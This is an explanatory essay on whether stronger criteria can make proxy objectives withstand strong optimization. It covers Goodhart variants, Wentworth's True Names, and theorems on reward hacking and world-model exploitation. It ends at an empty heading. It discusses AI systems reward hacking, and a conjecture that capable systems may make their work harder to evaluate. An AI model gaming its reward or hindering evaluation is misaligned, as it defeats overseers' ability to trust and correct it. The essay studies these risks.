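# Whether stronger criteria can make proxy objectives withstand strong optimization

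## Goodhart's law and the proposal to use stronger criteria

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimizes the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. Researchers have since applied it to school tests, citation counts, animal signalling and the training of AI systems, but they disagree about whether every measure is vulnerable. Some argue that all measures are imperfect stand-ins for what people want and will fail if optimized strongly enough. Others argue that some criteria are exact enough to leave an optimizer nothing to exploit, and that it makes sense to look for them.

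In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth retells a popular story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners reward the factory for the number of nails it makes, and it produces vast quantities of tiny, useless ones. They switch to rewarding total weight, and it produces big lumps of steel. The story is not documented history (the giant nail was a joke in a satirical magazine), but it helps define some terms. The *target* is what somebody actually wants, whether or not anyone can measure it or write it down. In the story, it is nails that hold things together. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that the factory optimizes instead, first count and then weight. *Optimization pressure* is how hard and how widely the factory searches its options for ones that score high on the proxy. Mild pressure, such as running the ordinary production line a little faster,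 would have raised the count and pleased the carpenters too. *Goodhart failure* begins where further optimization of the proxy stops helping the target or harms it.

AI training also optimizes a proxy. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores how well it did. Training then adjusts the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, so that it collects more reward. The reward is a proxy for what the designers want. When a system scores high in ways they did not intend, researchers call it reward hacking.

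Goodhart made his remark in 1975, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Central banks had begun to use monetary targets, and the statistical relationships behind those targets were breaking down. In a retrospective, *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he recalled that some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74, but that the breakdowns seemed worst for the quantities that the banks had chosen as targets. So he proposed, as a "humorous, throwaway line", that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that these regularities did hold in the data but depended heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Checking that a correlation is genuine therefore does not show that it will hold once it is used for control.

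### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures by mechanism. Their setting is a system with many possible states, where each state *s* has a value *G*(*s*) on the target and a value *M*(*s*) on the proxy. Somebody who cannot observe *G* accepts only states with *M*(*s*) at or above a threshold *c*. Raising *c* is one way to raise the optimization pressure. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

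- Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the target plus some error, choosing the highest scores also chooses large errors. In the example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players, but not the best ones.
- Extremal Goodhart comes from leaving the range in which anyone observed the relationship. Above its design limit a wind gauge may read too low, so its readings stop predicting damage just when the wind is strongest.
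- Causal Goodhart comes from intervening. A planner sites windmills by measured wind speed, and enough windmills in one area change the wind.
- Adversarial Goodhart comes from other agents with goals of their own. In another tale of doubtful history, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The windmill planner may have understood the wind well. Causal Goodhart can occur without ignorance or measurement error, so a check that only compares the proxy with past data can easily miss it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run longer. A reward model, a program trained to predict human ratings, may then learn to give longer answers higher scores, and a policy trained against it produces longer answers that are no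 better.

In the simplest case of regressional Goodhart, stronger selection on the proxy still raises the expected target value. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the target value and an independent error, both normally distributed around zero with the same spread. The expected target value is then half the proxy score, so it is 2 for an option that scores 4 and 3 for an option that scores 6. This changes with heavy-tailed error, whose extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that among the top scores, the target value can then even fall as the proxy score rises.

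Manheim and Garrabrant say the regressional effect is unavoidable whatever measure one picks, because an inexact metric must diverge from the goal in the tail. Their model assumes that the metric contains error, so it leaves open whether an exact metric is ever available. Wentworth addresses that question.

### A radio leak that nobody can read

Wentworth wrote for newcomers to alignment who wonder why some researchers study questions such as what an optimizer is. He starts from a deliberately naive plan in which people label actions or outcomes as good or bad and train an AI system to produce the good ones. One problem he sees is that when people mislabel something, training favours whatever looks good to them. Another is that even if every label is right, the system may learn a goal that matches the labels in training but not elsewhere. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproductive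 fitness, but humans now use condoms.

Both problems become serious under strong optimization, though they seem minor at first because most things that look good in ordinary life are good. Food arranged for photographs already tends to look better than it tastes, and a powerful AI system that optimized for appearances might produce a world that looks good but contains nothing of value.

Wentworth disagrees with the belief that everything is an imperfect proxy and that Goodhart failure always arrives eventually. His counterexample comes from electronics. Engineers designing a secure device worry that it leaks information by radio. They use zero correlation between the leaked signal and the signals inside as a proxy for zero leakage, and they build the device to meet that criterion. Correlation measures only linear association, meaning whether one quantity tends to rise or fall in proportion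 to the other. The proxy fails when a clever adversary later searches for a way around it and extracts information about the internal signals using fourth-order statistics, which average products of four signal values where correlation uses products of two.

A leak can reveal a secret even when its correlation with the secret is zero. Suppose the secret is either 1 or 3, and a device broadcasts that number with a plus or minus sign chosen by a fair coin toss. The leak averages zero whatever the secret is, so the two are uncorrelated. But an adversary who squares the leak gets 1 or 9 and learns the secret.

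Suppose the engineers had instead made the mutual information between the leak and the internal signals zero. Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. The leak would then have the same distribution whatever the secret is, so the adversary could learn nothing about the secret from the radio signal, whether by fourth-order statistics or by a method nobody has invented yet. The engineers would not have to foresee the attack or assume that the adversary is slow or stupid.

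The independence in this example is between what the adversary sees and the secret. A robust measure must still depend on its own target, because otherwise it would be useless as a measure. The type of condition, rather than independence itself, might carry over to other problems. Zero mutual information is a *stronger criterion*, meaning a condition that, when met, implies the wanted property in every case it covers, however hard somebody searches those cases.

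Wentworth calls a mathematical formulation of a concept its *True Name* if the formulation keeps working as intended under strong optimization. His test requires both proof and experimental evidence that systems satisfying the formulation also have the other properties people expect of the concept. Because people sometimes find such formulations, he concludes that Goodhart failure is not inevitable. He adds that the skill of finding them is rare, and suspects this is why so many people assume it cannot be done.

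He also admits that people can get the result without the formulation. Competitive markets and reputations solved the problem of making decent nails long before anybody had a rigorous theory of either. The one-time pad, a cipher whose random key is as long as the message, looked secure long before anyone could prove it. But people also got markets and encryption badly wrong many times, and without a formulation they had trouble telling which parts of a working arrangement made it work.

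The radio example is sound, so it refutes the claim that every criterion fails, but it is much weaker evidence that stronger criteria exist for other goals. Secrecy from a radio receiver is a narrow property with an exact definition in probability theory, whereas it is unclear whether human values have a True Name. The example also favours the proposal because the adversary attacks a finished device and can only choose how to read the leak, while the nail factory produces what the planners measure. If an AI system searched through device designs for one that scored zero on an *estimate* of mutual information, the estimate would again be a proxy, and a design with a leak that the estimator failed to detect would score as well as a secure one.

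### Whether proxy failure is inherent

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2024), John, Caldwell and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They group Goodhart-like effects under the name "proxy failure" and call it an inherent risk in goal-oriented systems. Their opening example is better documented than the nail factory. In 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for dead rats, and when the corpses became a nuisance, they paid for tails instead. Residents brought in thousands. Soon people noticed live rats without tails, and some residents were breeding rats for the bounty. When the programme ended, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the city had more rats than ever.

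John and colleagues conclude that proxies are almost inevitable in complex systems and that proxies inherit the limits of whoever uses them. Many goals are impossible to observe directly. For example, nobody can continuously count rats, let alone pay individual catchers based on the count. A perfect proxy for a complex goal would also have to reflect every future consequence of every action, which would require a predictor with unlimited knowledge. Finally, choosing consistently among options requires ranking them, which encourages the use of a single number.

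They then give two conditions under which a pressure towards failure arises. Rewards or selection must depend on the proxy, and the system must be complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that bypass the goal. These often take less effort than pursuing the goal itself (breeding a rat is easier than catching one), so a search for high scores tends to find them. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because random variation followed by selection will also find the easier route eventually.

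John and colleagues write that the pressure on a proxy "does not guarantee failure", and much of their article is about what limits it. A firm whose internal metrics drift too far from profit may go bankrupt, which gives its managers a reason to fix the metrics. Biologists also describe index signals, which an animal cannot fake because they are causally tied to the quality they advertise. John and colleagues offer the idea that complexity leads to failure as a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing.

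This contradicts the radio example less than it seems to. Zero mutual information works because it removes the second condition, since a device that satisfies it cannot leak its secrets over that radio channel. An index signal, if biologists are right about it, works for a similar reason. The remaining disagreement is about how often anyone can find such a criterion for a goal that matters. Wentworth chose a case in which the goal was already exact, while John and colleagues draw theirs from education, medicine, science and markets, where people struggle even to say what the goal is. Their pessimism seems justified in those fields.

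Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always do harm. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy includes some of the features that matter and omits others. Improving any feature uses resources, so maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. The results in Neth's examples are mixed. Suppose that happiness *x* and beauty *y* both matter, that true value is *x* + *y*, and that the feasible options are those with 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20 and neither feature below zero. An optimizer that maximizes only happiness ends at roughly *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a true value of 4.25. The best feasible option is worth about 6.64. The optimizer's result is a loss for somebody who started at (3, 3), worth 6, but a small gain for somebody who started at (2, 2), worth 4. Whether optimizing the proxy does harm depends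 on the starting point, the constraints, and how bad the neglected features can get.

### Three responses

Someone who doubts that an objective will withstand strong optimization can look for a better proxy or a stronger criterion, or weaken the optimizer. People tend to treat these approaches as the same, although they fail in different ways.

A *better proxy* agrees with the target more closely on the cases examined. The nail planners might pay only for nails of standard sizes, and the radio engineers might test fourth-order statistics as well as correlation. This often helps a good deal, but an adversary who can no longer exploit fourth-order statistics can try sixth-order ones. John and colleagues call this a "proxy treadmill", in which each repair prompts a new workaround. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, a commentary on their article, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and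 colleagues (2024) recommend keeping many different proxies in balance so that nobody optimizes any single one to excess. Their evidence is a set of parallels, from competing drives in the brain to populations of game-playing programs. These parallels make diversity look like a reasonable precaution, but they do not bound what an optimizer could do to the whole collection, and adding the proxies up into one score only creates another proxy.

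A stronger criterion is backed by a proof that covers every case, so it does not matter how many cases anyone has examined. The difficulty lies in stating exactly which property is wanted, proving that the criterion implies it, and building a system that meets the criterion. The result is a *guarantee*, a proved statement that the property holds whenever certain listed assumptions hold. It does not extend beyond what was proved. For example, a theorem that an adversary cannot read a device's radio transmissions does not rule out an attack that measures the device's power consumption.

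Weakening the optimizer means keeping the same proxy but limiting the search, by considering fewer options, stopping earlier, or staying near familiar behaviour. *Embedded Agency* explains why this helps in the extremal case, where typical outputs are safe and "optimizing too hard" leads out of the typical range. However, a limited search misses whatever good a longer one would have found, and one has to know roughly where to stop. Only people who control the optimizer can use this approach. Engineers cannot limit how hard an adversary searches, which may be part of why the clearest example of a stronger criterion comes from security.

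For anyone who has to judge whether an objective or a safety requirement will hold, the order of the questions matters, because an early answer can settle the case or show that a proof would address the wrong problem:

1. What is the target, what is the proxy, and who or what is optimizing it?
2. Does the proxy stay close to the target on every option that the optimizer can reach, or only on average over the cases that somebody has examined?
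3. If only on average, how much optimization can the proxy bear, and can anyone keep the optimizer below that level?
4. If nobody can, is there a condition that implies the wanted property in every case?
5. Can a useful system meet that condition in full? If it cannot, what does a relaxed version still rule out?
6. What does the proof assume, and does the real system satisfy those assumptions?
7. Can the optimizer influence its own evaluation, or change anything that the proof treats as fixed?

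## Checking whether the proxy is close everywhere or only on average

An inexact proxy can withstand full maximization. If the proxy score is within *e* of the target value for every available option, then the option with the highest score has a target value at most 2*e* below the best available.

The proof is short. The winning option is worth at least its score minus *e*. Its score is at least as high as the truly best option's score, because it won. The best option's score, in turn, is at least its true value minus *e*. With *P* for the proxy and *T* for the target:

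*T*(winner) ≥ *P*(winner) − *e* ≥ *P*(best) − *e* ≥ *T*(best) − 2*e*

For example, if a hiring panel's marks out of 100 are never more than 3 points off, the candidate with the top mark is at most 6 points worse than the best candidate. The gap reaches 6 points only when the panel marks the best candidate 3 points too low and the one it hires 3 points too high.

The proof holds however many options there are and however cleverly anyone searches them. Closeness on every option is therefore a stronger criterion, like zero mutual information in the radio example, although it only keeps the loss small. It doesn't require exact measurements, which meets the objection that real ones are never exact. Wentworth describes Goodhart problems as problems of generalization, not approximation. A wind gauge that is always slightly off does little harm, unlike one that fails only in strong wind.

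The same steps give a sharper bound. If an option's error is its score minus its true value, the loss is at most the winner's error minus the best option's error. An error that is the same for every option cancels out, so a panel that marks every candidate 10 points too high still hires the best one. Underrating bad options is also harmless, however large the error, because they wouldn't be chosen anyway.

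### A small average error

People usually test a proxy by measuring its average error on a sample, which is much weaker evidence than showing that it is close everywhere. Suppose that all but one of a million plans have target values between 0 and 1, and the proxy is exact on those. The remaining plan is worth −100 but scores 2. The proxy is off by 102 on that plan, so its mean error over the million is about 0.0001. An optimizer that examines every plan still picks the bad one, because no other plan scores above 1.

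A weaker search would probably be fine. Someone who draws 100 plans at random and takes the highest scorer has a 0.0001 probability of drawing the bad plan. With 10,000 draws the probability is 0.01, and the expected loss is about 1, the value of the best good plan. By the same calculation, a tester who checks 10,000 random plans has a 99% chance of finding no error.

A mean error limits the worst error, but only loosely. Over a million equally weighted plans, the largest error can be a million times the mean. To guarantee from the mean alone that no plan is off by more than 0.05, the tester would need a mean error below 0.00000005, about two thousand times smaller than the one here. The tester would also have to average over all the plans, since a sample can miss a plan with a large error.

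Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this for learned rewards in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A reward model learns from a distribution of data, and training then pushes the policy towards behaviour that may be rare in that data. They show that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees a policy that performs nearly as well as the best one. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can reach that level and still produce a policy far worse than the best one. Similar problems remain when training penalizes the policy for straying from a reference policy, a common precaution with language models. A low test error is therefore weak evidence that the policy will be good without knowing how well the test data cover the behaviour that optimization will reach.

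### Proxies that never reverse the order

A proxy may not need to be numerically close to the target, since an optimizer uses it only to decide which option is better. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy ranks policies correctly. They compare policies by expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. Two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies A and B such that A earns more on one function and B on the other. If the set contains no such pair, the functions are *unhackable*, and no improvement on the proxy can lower the target reward.

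Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because if one set of rooms scores higher on it than another, including the kitchen in the lower-scoring set can at most make the two sets equal in true value. A proxy that ignores differences in the rooms' values can also be hackable or unhackable, depending on those values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning only the kitchen.

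A proxy can be unhackable without being good enough to maximize. The proxy that covers only the attic and bedroom gives the same score whether or not the robot cleans the kitchen, so a robot that maximizes it may leave the kitchen dirty. A proxy that gives every policy the same score is also unhackable, but it is useless for choosing a policy.

The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can randomize. Suppose policy A always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen, while policy B always cleans the attic and kitchen and cleans the bedroom with probability 0.99. A scores higher than B on the proxy (2 versus 1.99), but B is worth more to the owner (2.99 versus 2).

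Skalse and colleagues' first theorem shows that this is typical. It applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that some policy in the set stays in it however its action probabilities are slightly changed. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set and neither values all the policies equally, they must rank the policies identically. A proxy that ranks the policies differently from the target therefore either values them all equally or reverses some comparison.

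A policy's *visit counts* record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its total reward is the sum of each visit count times the reward for that action in that state. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of visit counts in which total reward rises fastest. If two reward functions define different directions, some small change to the policy raises one total and lowers the other.

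The theorem still applies when we consider only policies within a fixed margin of the best achievable reward, or only nearly deterministic policies, because each of these sets contains an open set.

Finite sets of policies are different, and they include the set of all deterministic policies in these environments. Skalse and colleagues claimed that for any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is not constant and ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. The original claim fails for a set of two policies, A and B, because any reward function puts A first, puts B first or ties them, so a partner that neither reverses the order nor ties them must rank them identically. The correction is minor,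 since three policies whose visit counts form a triangle satisfy the condition.

The proof for finite sets gradually changes the reward function towards its opposite. A comparison must become a tie before it reverses, and the reward function at the first tie is the partner. This shows that a partner exists, but it may be no easier to write down than the target, and it may erase a distinction people care about.

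These theorems show that reversals are almost unavoidable, but not that they do much harm. The definition counts reversals of any size. It also counts policies that do badly on the proxy and well on the target, which an optimizer is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which won't stumble on a solution to climate change. They acknowledge that a hackable pair is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking, yet they conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Being hackable does not by itself make a reward unsafe to optimize. The hiring panel whose marks are within 3 points will often reverse two close candidates, so its marks are hackable, but the candidate it ranks first is never more than 6 points worse than the best one. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work could tolerate small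 reversals, but applying that tolerance would still require knowing how large the error can be on the worst option.

### Errors in a world model

A system with a perfect reward function can still choose bad actions if it predicts their consequences badly. A *world model* is a learned simulator of how an environment responds to actions, and some AI systems plan or train entirely inside one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the definition of hacking to this case. A world model is exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality.

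On any set of policies that contains an open set, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks the policies exactly as reality does or gives them all the same value. The first theorem on reward hacking is a special case of this result. Skalse and colleagues' proof does not carry over directly, because total reward is not linear in the simulator's probabilities, but the result can still be proved because total reward is a smooth function of the policy's action probabilities (a ratio of polynomials). If the direction of steepest improvement in the simulator differs anywhere from the direction in reality, some small change of policy raises total reward in one and lowers it in the other. If the two directions agree throughout an open set, the rankings agree everywhere.

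For finite sets of policies, there is no matching guarantee that an imperfect but unexploitable model exists. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the counterexample consists of three policies that every possible world model ranks in the same correct order. No model ranks them differently, so there is nothing to exploit.

The paper's more useful result concerns large reversals. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 per step and lets *δ* be the largest gap, over every state and action, between the simulator's probabilities and the real ones (the total variation distance). It also uses an *effective horizon* *h*, roughly the number of steps ahead for which rewards still count. The value of any policy in the simulator then differs from its real value by at most

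*B* = *h* − *h* / (1 + (*h* − 1)*δ*)

With *δ* = 0.001 and a horizon of 10 steps, *B* is about 0.09, or roughly 1% of the maximum total reward of 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, it is about 9, or 9% of the maximum of 100, because errors compound. Since *B* limits the error for every policy, the 2*e* argument applies, and a planner that maximizes reward in the simulator gets at most 2*B* less in reality than the best policy would. The paper adds the same two error bounds to prove that the simulator and reality can't rank two policies in opposite orders with both gaps larger than *B*.

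This guarantee depends on *δ*, which is a worst case over all states and actions, but developers usually report a world model's average accuracy. A model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about one rare action, and a planner that searches for high reward may choose that action because of the error.

### Features that the proxy omits

A proxy can also measure every feature it includes exactly and still fail because it omits others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, which presents the model behind Neth's example of happiness and beauty. Their first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimizer could lower an omitted feature further, use the freed resources to raise a measured one, and score higher.

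They illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose no feature can fall below zero and the designers maximize only the sum of revenue and engagement quality. They get about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. This is harmful if the system started with a higher total than that.

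A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing any such proxy eventually drives true value below any given level. Provided some omitted feature can fall far enough, this happens if and only if what Neth calls *Compactness* holds: for any level of value, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. This means that moving far enough in any direction eventually makes the world either infeasible or worse than that level.

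The sharper form of the 2*e* bound shows why that proviso matters. In the happiness example, the proxy's error is exactly the beauty it leaves out. The constraint keeps beauty between 0 and about 4.25, so maximizing happiness alone loses at most 4.25 compared with the best state. The actual loss is about 2.4. If beauty could fall without limit, the error would be unbounded and the bound would give no protection.

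Neth objects that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It holds in the happiness example, where maximizing happiness alone hurts somebody who starts at (3, 3) but helps somebody who starts at (2, 2). Compactness therefore does not determine whether harm occurs. It also rules out any measure of value that has a floor. Rescaling true value to lie between 0 and 1, while keeping the same order, makes Compactness fail even though the optimizer makes the same choices with the same consequences.

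He proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best state, because it drives all the omitted features to their minimum. *Actual Balance*, which is stronger, holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then produces a state worse than today's. In the example, the best state without beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for the person who starts at (3, 3), worth 6, and fails for the one who starts at (2, 2), worth 4.

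These conditions fit the problem better and assume less about the target. Actual Balance depends only on the order of states, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it states that a world without the neglected feature would be worse than the present one. People can apply it by asking whether any amount of what the proxy measures would make up for losing that feature altogether, which they can sometimes answer without measuring anything. A university department that counts publications can probably say that no number of papers would make up for their having no significance. The results also cover only where optimization ends, not how soon the harm begins.

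Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to forbid the optimizer from changing any feature the proxy omits. The designers can then build a proxy that equals true value on every state the optimizer can still reach. However, they would have to protect a large set of features that they may not have thought of. The other remedy is to let people update the proxy as the world changes, so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each step then improves true value, provided the optimizer wastes no resources and moves slowly compared with the updates. Without the assumption about waste, the best guaranteed result comes from switching the system off immediately, because it might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain in score. Neth points out that choosing the right features requires measuring how much each one matters in each state,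 and people use proxies because they cannot do that.

### Evaluations that cover only some qualities

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) make the stronger claim that reward hacking in AI training is a structural equilibrium. They argue that it will appear under any training method because every evaluation covers fewer qualities than people care about. In their model, an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among many qualities of its work, with diminishing returns to each, and an evaluation rewards some of these qualities. The parameter *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation rather than the designers' real objective drives the system's behaviour. An unmeasured quality therefore gets only 1 − *λ* of its proper weight, while a measured one gets that share plus a reward from the evaluation.

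They prove that the system never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the ideal allocation would. They also prove that when every quality receives some effort, the system puts strictly less into an unmeasured quality than the ideal allocation would, and the overall result falls short of the ideal. Most of this conclusion follows from the assumption about weights, which they list separately from their axioms as a "behavioral regularity" assumption.

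The shortfall can be modest. Suppose there are two equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and two units of effort. The ideal is to spend one unit on each, for a total quality of 2. Let *λ* be 0.5 and let the evaluation reward the first quality at its true weight. The system then spends 1.6 units on the first quality and 0.4 on the second, for a total of about 1.90, which is about 5% below the ideal and far better than no effort. The theorem is about the shortfall from the ideal, whereas the term "reward hacking" ordinarily also suggests that optimization has done harm.

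The proof also has a gap when some qualities receive no effort. Wang and Huang say that their conclusions become stronger in this case, but they can fail. If one measured quality matters so much that the ideal allocation puts all effort into it, the system does the same, and the loss is zero. Minimal Balance then fails, because the best allocation leaves every unmeasured quality at its minimum.

A second result concerns AI agents that use tools. Each tool adds something to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Five checks per tool could cover 91% of the 55 but only about 10% of the 5,050. Coverage falls towards zero as tools are added if the number of checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. The arithmetic is right, but it counts every quality equally,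 and the uncovered ones might matter little. Wang and Huang also cite their first result to claim that distortion must grow as coverage falls, but that result does not establish this.

They also argue that a single overall score for a whole piece of work could not escape the problem, because one number carries so little information. This is unconvincing, because the designers' objective in their own model is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and an evaluator that reported this sum correctly would cause no distortion. Distortion depends on whether the evaluator is accurate on everything the system can do, not on how many numbers it reports.

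The paper's two most alarming claims are stated as conjectures: that above some level of capability, a system will start spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate, and that a more capable system could then leave its designers worse off. The argument assumes that the coverage of evaluation does not expand, and may shrink, as capability grows, and part of the proof is missing. Both conjectures are plausible enough to plan for, but the theorems about a fixed evaluation do not support them.

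### What a better proxy would need

The sharper bound, the winner's error minus the best option's error, implies that a proxy need not be accurate everywhere. If it overrates no reachable option by more than *e*, and underrates some very good option by no more than *e*, then the option that maximizes it is at most 2*e* worse than that good option. The first requirement is the harder one to meet because it covers every option the optimizer can reach, while the second covers a single option that people can examine closely. A designer can make the first easier to meet by giving low scores to anything unfamiliar, but the optimizer will then miss unfamiliar options that are good.

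Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) work in roughly this direction in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They start with a flawed reward function written by a person, train a policy on it, and collect preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. They then use these preferences to learn a correction that mainly lowers the reward where the original was too high. They tested the method on watering tomatoes, managing insulin, controlling highway traffic and setting pandemic restrictions. In the tomato environment, a simulated gardener could stand at a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes look watered. The method matched or beat every alternative they tried in all four environments, usually with fewer comparisons, but a program with access to the true reward supplied the preferences instead of people.

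The improvement is real, but the guarantee is narrow. Under assumptions that include noiseless preferences, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing, the repaired reward is unhackable relative to two policies, the trained one and the reference, which means only that it does not reverse the comparison between them. They also optimized the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, results stayed as good or improved. In the insulin task, results eventually got worse because the additional optimization reached behaviour on which nobody had corrected the reward.

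## Estimating how much optimization a proxy can bear

If nobody can bound a proxy's error on every option, designers have to estimate how much optimization it can bear before it stops helping. The simplest model writes

proxy = target + error

and again treats stronger optimization as a higher threshold on the proxy score. What matters is the expected target value of the options that pass it.

As in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, if the score is the sum of the target and an independent error, both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected target value is half the score, or 5 for an option that scores 10. Extreme values are so rare under a normal distribution that a high score is more likely to come from two fairly large values than from a single huge one. The joint density of two 5s is proportional to e^−25, and that of a 10 and a 0 to e^−50.

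Suppose instead that the error follows the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. About one option in a thousand has an error above 10, while only one in 3.5 million has a target value above 5. Most options that score 10 therefore have a large error and an ordinary target value. Because the error and target value are independent, a large error is no evidence of a high or low target value. As the threshold rises, the expected target value falls back to 0, its average before any optimization.

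This table gives the expected target value of an option with a given proxy score:

| Proxy score | Normal error, variance 1 | Normal error, variance 3 | Heavy-tailed error, variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 0.04 |

At a score of 3, the heavy-tailed proxy does better than the normal one with the same variance. Someone who tested both under mild selection would therefore pick the heavy-tailed proxy, even though it fails under stronger selection.

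Even when the error is fully independent of the target, as in the last column, independence doesn't prevent failure by itself, because it doesn't limit how large the error can be. By contrast, a leak's independence from a secret is enough to prevent failure.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. If the error is independent of the target and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than usual), and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected target value returns to its original mean as the threshold rises. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential and the target has no upper limit, the expected target value grows without bound.

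Exponential errors fall in between. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, includes a case in which target values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error is exponential with mean 0.1, the expected target value rises to about 0.9, after which further optimization neither helps nor hurts.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between proxy and target is *ρ*, selecting a fraction of the options smaller than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) may be counterproductive. That limit is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors they give a much looser limit, and a correlation of 0.99 then supports selecting about one option in 50 billion before the proxy stops being informative among the top scores. Estimating how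 much optimization is safe therefore requires some knowledge of the tails as well as the correlation.

### Errors that depend on the target

Real errors are rarely independent of the target. For example, an answer may score well because it flatters the reader, even though the flattery makes it worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every target value, yet maximizing the proxy drives the expected target value down without limit. In their example, the most extreme errors occur where the target value is lowest, so selecting for high scores favors options with very low target values.

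Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. They distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises:

- No Goodhart effect: the proxy and target stay positively correlated among the top scorers, and the expected target value approaches its maximum.
- Benign: that correlation fades to zero, but the expected target value still approaches its maximum.
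- Weak: the expected target value stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the expected target value falls to its minimum.

The normal example above is benign because the top scorers are all good options, even though the small differences between their scores reveal little about the target. The heavy-tailed example is weak because the target value returns to its mean, not its minimum.

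When target and error are jointly normal, dependence is easy to include. Let the target have variance *a*, the error variance *b*, and let their covariance be *c*. An option's expected target value is then its score times

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the result stays benign as long as the target varies more than the error. It can be harmful when the error varies more. For example, with *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so an option that scores 10 has an expected target value of −2.5. But such a proxy is negatively correlated with the target from the start, so even a crude test should reveal the problem.

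The failure in the heavy-tailed example is harder to detect. The target follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and options with low target values tend to have large errors. In the simplest version, the expected target value is roughly 0.1 among options that score above 10 and 0.01 among those above 100, and it approaches the minimum of zero as the threshold rises. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because large errors are then tied to even lower target values. The example proves that strong failure can happen, not that it is common. Judging a real proxy requires examining what its highest-scoring mistakes look like as well as how large they are.

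### Overoptimization curves for language models

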